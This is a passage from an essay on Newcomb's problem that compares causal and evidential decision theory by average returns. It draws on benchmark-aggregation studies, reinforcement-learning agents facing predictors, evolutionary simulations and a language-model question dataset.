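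CDT can take some of this into account. Suppose a buyer thinks a box is worth 50 cents more than its price, but expects that buying it will bring three more offers, each of which he will accept at an average loss of 25 cents. Buying now would cause those later losses, which total 75 cents on average, so CDT recommends declining. This protects him only if sellers choose whom to approach based on past purchases. If they use a personality test he took years ago, declining today will not prevent the later offers.

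Differences in how often agents face a problem can reverse a ranking even when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Suppose a perfect predictor invites every two-boxer to play Newcomb's game but only one in 10,000 one-boxers. One-boxers who play get $1,000,000 and two-boxers who play get $1,000. Averaged over everyone, including those never invited, one-boxers get $100 and two-boxers get $1,000. EDT still tells an invited agent to take one box, but its followers do better only if returns are averaged per game rather than per person.

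So one theory can do at least as well as another in every problem and still do worse overall. In the case of the blackmailer who sometimes misjudges people, payers do better than refusers among people who receive her letter, and no worse among people who don't. Refusers still lose less on average because they rarely receive one. The whole-set dominance test is therefore safe only when everyone faces the same mixture of problems.

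### Evidence from machine-learning benchmarks

Developers of AI systems face a similar scoring problem. They compare systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and combine the results into one ranking. Researchers can keep the results fixed and measure how much the ranking changes under a different rule for combining them.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, did this for two benchmarks that ask AI systems to make existing software run faster. GSO has 102 tasks and SWE-fficiency has 498. On GSO, a system scores a point for each task where its working edit is at least as fast as an expert's. On SWE-fficiency, each task gets a ratio, the system's speed-up divided by the expert's, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratios:

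N / Σ (1 / max(ratio, 0.001)),

where N is the number of tasks. A task on which the system matches the expert adds 1 to the sum at the bottom, while a complete failure can add 1,000.

Eight systems appeared in both rankings, which makes 28 pairs. The official rankings ordered nine pairs differently, and one system was seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. Chen and colleagues then rescored the recorded results, applying the same rule to both benchmarks. The rankings ordered six pairs differently under GSO's rule and 11 under SWE-fficiency's. Using one rule for both didn't remove the differences, so the choice of tasks matters as well as the scoring rule.

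In SWE-fficiency, each system's ten worst tasks out of 498 made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum that determined its score. When Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum, six of the eight systems changed rank. They don't claim that 0.5 is the right minimum, and they think some users could reasonably choose to penalize severe failures heavily.

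Newcomb's problem influences average dollars in the same way that those ten tasks influence SWE-fficiency's score. In both cases, capping a few large results or changing the weights shows how much the ranking depends on them. This also works for decision theories if each theory's figures come from fresh runs and not from replays of boxes prepared for someone else, because the contents of Newcomb's box, unlike the software tasks, depend on who is going to choose. If followers of different theories face different mixtures of problems, no single set of new weights will correct the comparison.

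In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) consider competitors who adapt to the test by training a model on some of the benchmark's own tasks. This raises the model's scores on those tasks and leaves its other scores unchanged. Without retraining any models, they used the recorded scores of 4,507 models on 24 reasoning tasks to calculate the smallest number of tasks each model's developer would have to train on to rank it first. The median model needed 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the ordinary average and 12 under the median score. On another benchmark, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the medians were 44.5 subjects under mean win rate and 16 under the ordinary average.

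A decision theory with an exception for Newcomb's problem is like a model trained on one of the test's tasks. That exception is enough to put it ahead of EDT and CDT in average dollars on the pair of problems above. Gordienko and colleagues' results suggest that counting wins would usually make this strategy harder, because a competitor has to improve on more tasks. But their calculation doesn't cover hosts who respond to the exceptions. If a follower of CDT learns to decline whenever someone offers him one of two closed boxes, the seller can offer three boxes at $1 each instead, again putting $3 in every box she expects him not to buy. By the causal formula, at least one box now has a two-thirds or greater chance of being full, so he buys. If she is still right 75% of the time, he again loses 25 cents on average, although he would have passed a test made up of her earlier offers.

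## Returns when the predictor is built or simulated

The seller's 75% accuracy is stipulated, as is the 90% accuracy of Newcomb's predictor. Some authors have instead described a predictor in enough detail to derive its accuracy or run it on a computer. In these cases, who ends up richer depends largely on whether the predictor responds to the act, the agent's policy or the type of agent.

### Predicting from a person's category

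Neal wants a Newcomb problem that someone could stage with present-day methods. His predictor sorts people by facts such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and it has data on how many people in each category take one box. If it always forecast each category's majority choice, it would rarely be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, so it makes some forecasts at random.

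In one example, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor that forecasts each category's majority choice is correct for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, it is correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, the highest equal accuracy it can reach. In an example with three categories, the highest equal accuracy is 70.7%. Both figures are far above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT start to disagree.

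With the usual prizes, the first example gives these results for 1,000 people:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 40 people, $139,000 on average | 760 people, $140,000 on average |
| Smaller category | 110 people, $1,000,000 each | 90 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Everyone | About $770,000 on average | About $231,000 on average |

One-boxers average about $539,000 more than two-boxers overall, even though two-boxers average $1,000 more within each category. The predictor bases its prediction on a person's category, which is fixed before they hear of the boxes. A two-boxer who took one box instead would still be in the same category and have the same chance of a full box.

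As with Cassandra's philosophy student, EDT would also tell her to take both boxes if she knew her category and the predictor's rule. Neal therefore suggests using categories people can't easily identify in themselves, such as those based on brain volume or gene variants.

The predictor also needs data, and Neal thinks it can't get this by asking people what they would do, because people often choose differently when the choice is real. It has to stage fake Newcomb problems, perhaps with bribed witnesses who vouch for its accuracy. If the resulting choices can't be predicted as accurately as it claimed, it tries again with a lower claimed accuracy, until it finds one that is true when people believe it. Neal thinks some accuracy above 50.05% would probably work, but he can't rule out that none would.

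Neal also discusses a real experiment from 1992, in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. One box held 20 points and the other held 250 or nothing. According to the experimenters, 92% of people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. On those figures, one-boxers would average 230 points and two-boxers 62.5. In the experiment, 65% of participants took one box. But the program did not exist, and Neal guesses that the experimenters always put the 250 points in. If so, two-boxers got 270 points and one-boxers got 250.

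### Neal's case for taking both boxes

Neal approaches Newcomb's problem through two simpler cases. The first is a version of the smoking lesion problem in which the lesion affects how people make decisions, not how much they want to smoke. Everyone has the same craving, so nobody can tell from her craving whether she has the lesion, and the tickle defence does not help EDT. Neal thinks people should still smoke.

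The second is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population, based on what most members choose. Suppose people know that 80% of them choose the same way, but not which way. Someone who considers herself typical will be 80% confident that the majority chooses as she does, so under EDT she should take one box. Yet everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Neal concludes that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument fails here.

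The average-return argument for one-boxing fails within one population, but an evidentialist could combine several. For example, there could be two towns of 100 people, one with 80 one-boxers and full boxes, and the other with 20 one-boxers and empty boxes. Across both towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live in the town with full boxes.

In the standard problem, many influences could connect a participant's choice with the choices of the people the predictor studied, such as shared books, religion or ancestry. Neal thinks that if the participant knew exactly how these influences worked, she should clearly take both boxes. He argues that since this is true however they work, she should also take both when she doesn't know. He suspects that uncertainty about the causes leads people into what Shafir and Tversky called "quasi-magical thinking".

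Ahmed rejects this kind of inference from cases where a person knows the causes to cases where she doesn't. He thinks a person who knows the causes faces a different problem, because her choice no longer gives her any evidence about the box. Someone who groups instances by what agents know is unlikely to accept Neal's argument.

### Predicting by simulating thoughts

Neal doubts that any set of categories could make a predictor 99.99% accurate. A participant's choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or her pencil breaks, so the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail. On the view of consciousness that Neal assumes, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell that it wasn't the real participant.

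This changes CDT's advice. The participant thinks she is equally likely to be the real person or the simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. The causal advantage of one-boxing is therefore

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

In this case the predictor responds to the simulation's choice, which is itself an act. CDT recommends taking one box because that choice comes before the predictor fills the box. The calculation assumes that the simulation cares about what the real person receives. CDT would still recommend both boxes to someone who cared about the money only if she were real. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the simulation and the real person have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which one she is.

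Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes by the majority. Taking one box with a probability of about 99.983% then gives the highest average return, which is eight cents more than a million dollars. He admits that the gain is "underwhelming", but it means that neither always taking one box nor always taking both has the highest average return.

Neal thinks simulating a human being this closely is almost certainly impossible. If he is right that a nearly perfect predictor would need such a simulation, the intuition that one should take one box when the predictor is nearly perfect does not favor EDT over CDT.

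### When the predictor reads a learner's policy

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns from rewards by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a common kind, the "value-based" agent, which estimates the average reward from each act and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate.

Their predictor responds to the agent's policy, which here means its probability of choosing each act. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 units with probability p. Taking both boxes adds 5. One-boxing then averages 10p and two-boxing averages 10p + 5, so the policy as a whole averages

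p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to always take one box, which returns 10 on average. But suppose a learner nearly always takes one box and occasionally tries both. Those trials return about 15, so it starts taking both boxes more often, and the opaque box is then empty more often. Taking both still returns 5 more than taking one at every stage, so if the learner settles on a policy, it will be to take both boxes, which returns 5 on average.

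Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a learner keeps trying every act, its estimates become accurate if its policy settles, and it comes to choose the act with the highest estimate. Any policy it settles on must be "strongly ratifiable", meaning it uses only acts that are best given that policy. Two-boxing is the only such policy in Newcomb's problem. The learner's estimates compare acts under the same policy, much as a replay compares them with the same boxes. A learner that stops exploring may settle on one-boxing and earn 10, because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would pay.

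Some learners never settle on a policy. If Death knows a man's policy but can't foresee his final choice, the man does best to go to each city half the time. This is the only strongly ratifiable policy, and a learner that always gives one act most of the probability can't settle on it. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where losing carries a large penalty, the learners in Bell and colleagues' tests moved between the options in longer and longer cycles, so their average return could depend on when the experimenter stops measuring.

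The problem is easier when the predictor forecasts the act. Bell and colleagues note that it is then an ordinary learning task, provided the predictor's accuracy is fixed and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. With 90% accuracy and the usual prizes, a learner's estimates should approach the two options' evidential expected values, so it should learn to take one box. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), basic learners facing a version of Newcomb's problem learned to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which in that setting was close to their expected reward.

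### An agent that compares whole policies

An agent can do well against a predictor that reads its policy if it compares policies instead of acts. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested such an agent with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent takes one box with probability p, a predictor with accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability

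(2α − 1)p + (1 − α).

If a policy takes one box with probability p, a perfect predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p, and a predictor with 50% accuracy forecasts it half the time regardless of p. The policy's average return in dollars is ten times the probability of a one-boxing forecast, plus 1 − p. Always taking one box is best when the predictor's accuracy, α, is above 0.55, the same threshold that EDT's formula gives for these prizes. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box averages $9 and always taking both averages $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the corresponding return.

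The agent is "infra-Bayesian", which means it can leave some possibilities without probabilities and judge each policy by the worst of them. In Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Any agent that compared policies using the same information would have done as well, so being infra-Bayesian doesn't explain its success. The researchers say it outperforms classical decision theories, but they report no returns for agents following CDT or EDT, and they accept that EDT also takes one box in this problem.

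They did run rival agents in a task without a predictor. Each agent chose repeatedly between two slot-machine arms, and in "risky" worlds the arm that usually paid better sometimes cost 1,000 units. The table gives each agent's median regret, the amount by which its expected reward fell short of the best possible policy's:

| | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs | Bayesian agent that thinks 1% of worlds are risky |
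|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of worlds are risky | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% of worlds are risky | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than the misinformed one when most worlds are risky and much worse when most are safe.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, let the environment simulate the agent and respond to what it would do. They propose scoring agents across a battery of such environments to measure self-reflection rather than rational choice.

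### Agents that reproduce according to their returns

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated populations in which agents with higher returns were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. In one simulation, 10,000 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Each got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 1. A third of the agents followed CDT's recommendation and always defected, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT.

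Before choosing, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation, FDT agents could expect to average 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and FDT then spread through the population. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than the defectors. When CDT agents began as a large majority, FDT still took over, but only if random mutations kept adding FDT agents.

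Because the signal reveals an agent's type, agents that make the same choices can get different returns. Imagine a rare defector that looks like an FDT agent 90% of the time. It would average 4 against defectors, 10 against cooperators and 9.4 against FDT agents, or 7.8 overall, more than any type in Topper's simulation. Other defectors would make the same choices but average only 6.1. The problem therefore doesn't meet Yudkowsky and Soares's condition for fairness, which is that payoffs depend only on what agents do.

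Topper also simulated Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor was 99% accurate about what an agent would do on seeing the large prize, so it responded to the agent's policy. With prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, the expected average return is 9,910 for FDT agents and 1,100 for CDT agents. FDT quickly spread through a population of 3,000, even when every agent initially followed CDT.

Topper hoped to settle "empirically" whether it makes sense to leave the smaller prize behind. But the simulation had the predictor's accuracy built in and made a new forecast for every agent in every round, so FDT's higher average followed from the set-up. The people Arntzenius called insane would have spread for the same reason. FDT's success doesn't show what to choose after the forecast, which is the point in dispute.

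### Questions for language models

Researchers have also put Newcomb-like problems to language models. Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024) published a set of questions for this in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Its capability questions, such as what EDT recommends in a particular case, have undisputed answers, while decision theorists disagree about its attitude questions, such as whether to take one box. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to favour EDT more on the attitude questions. Researchers also used the set in a 2026 study of cooperation between language models.

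A model's share of answers favouring one theory is not an average return, because no predictor has filled any boxes in response to the model. Suppose a model says it would take one box in 80% of its answers and would choose in the same proportions if it were playing for money. With the usual prizes, its average return could be any of these:

| What the predictor goes by | Opaque box | Average return |
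|---|---|---|
| Each act, with 90% accuracy | Full for 90% of one-box choices and 10% of two-box choices | $740,200 |
| The model's more likely choice | Always full | $1,000,200 |
| A belief that all language models take both boxes | Always empty | $200 |

If the model took one box every time, its return would rise to $900,000 in the first row but fall by $200 in each of the other two.
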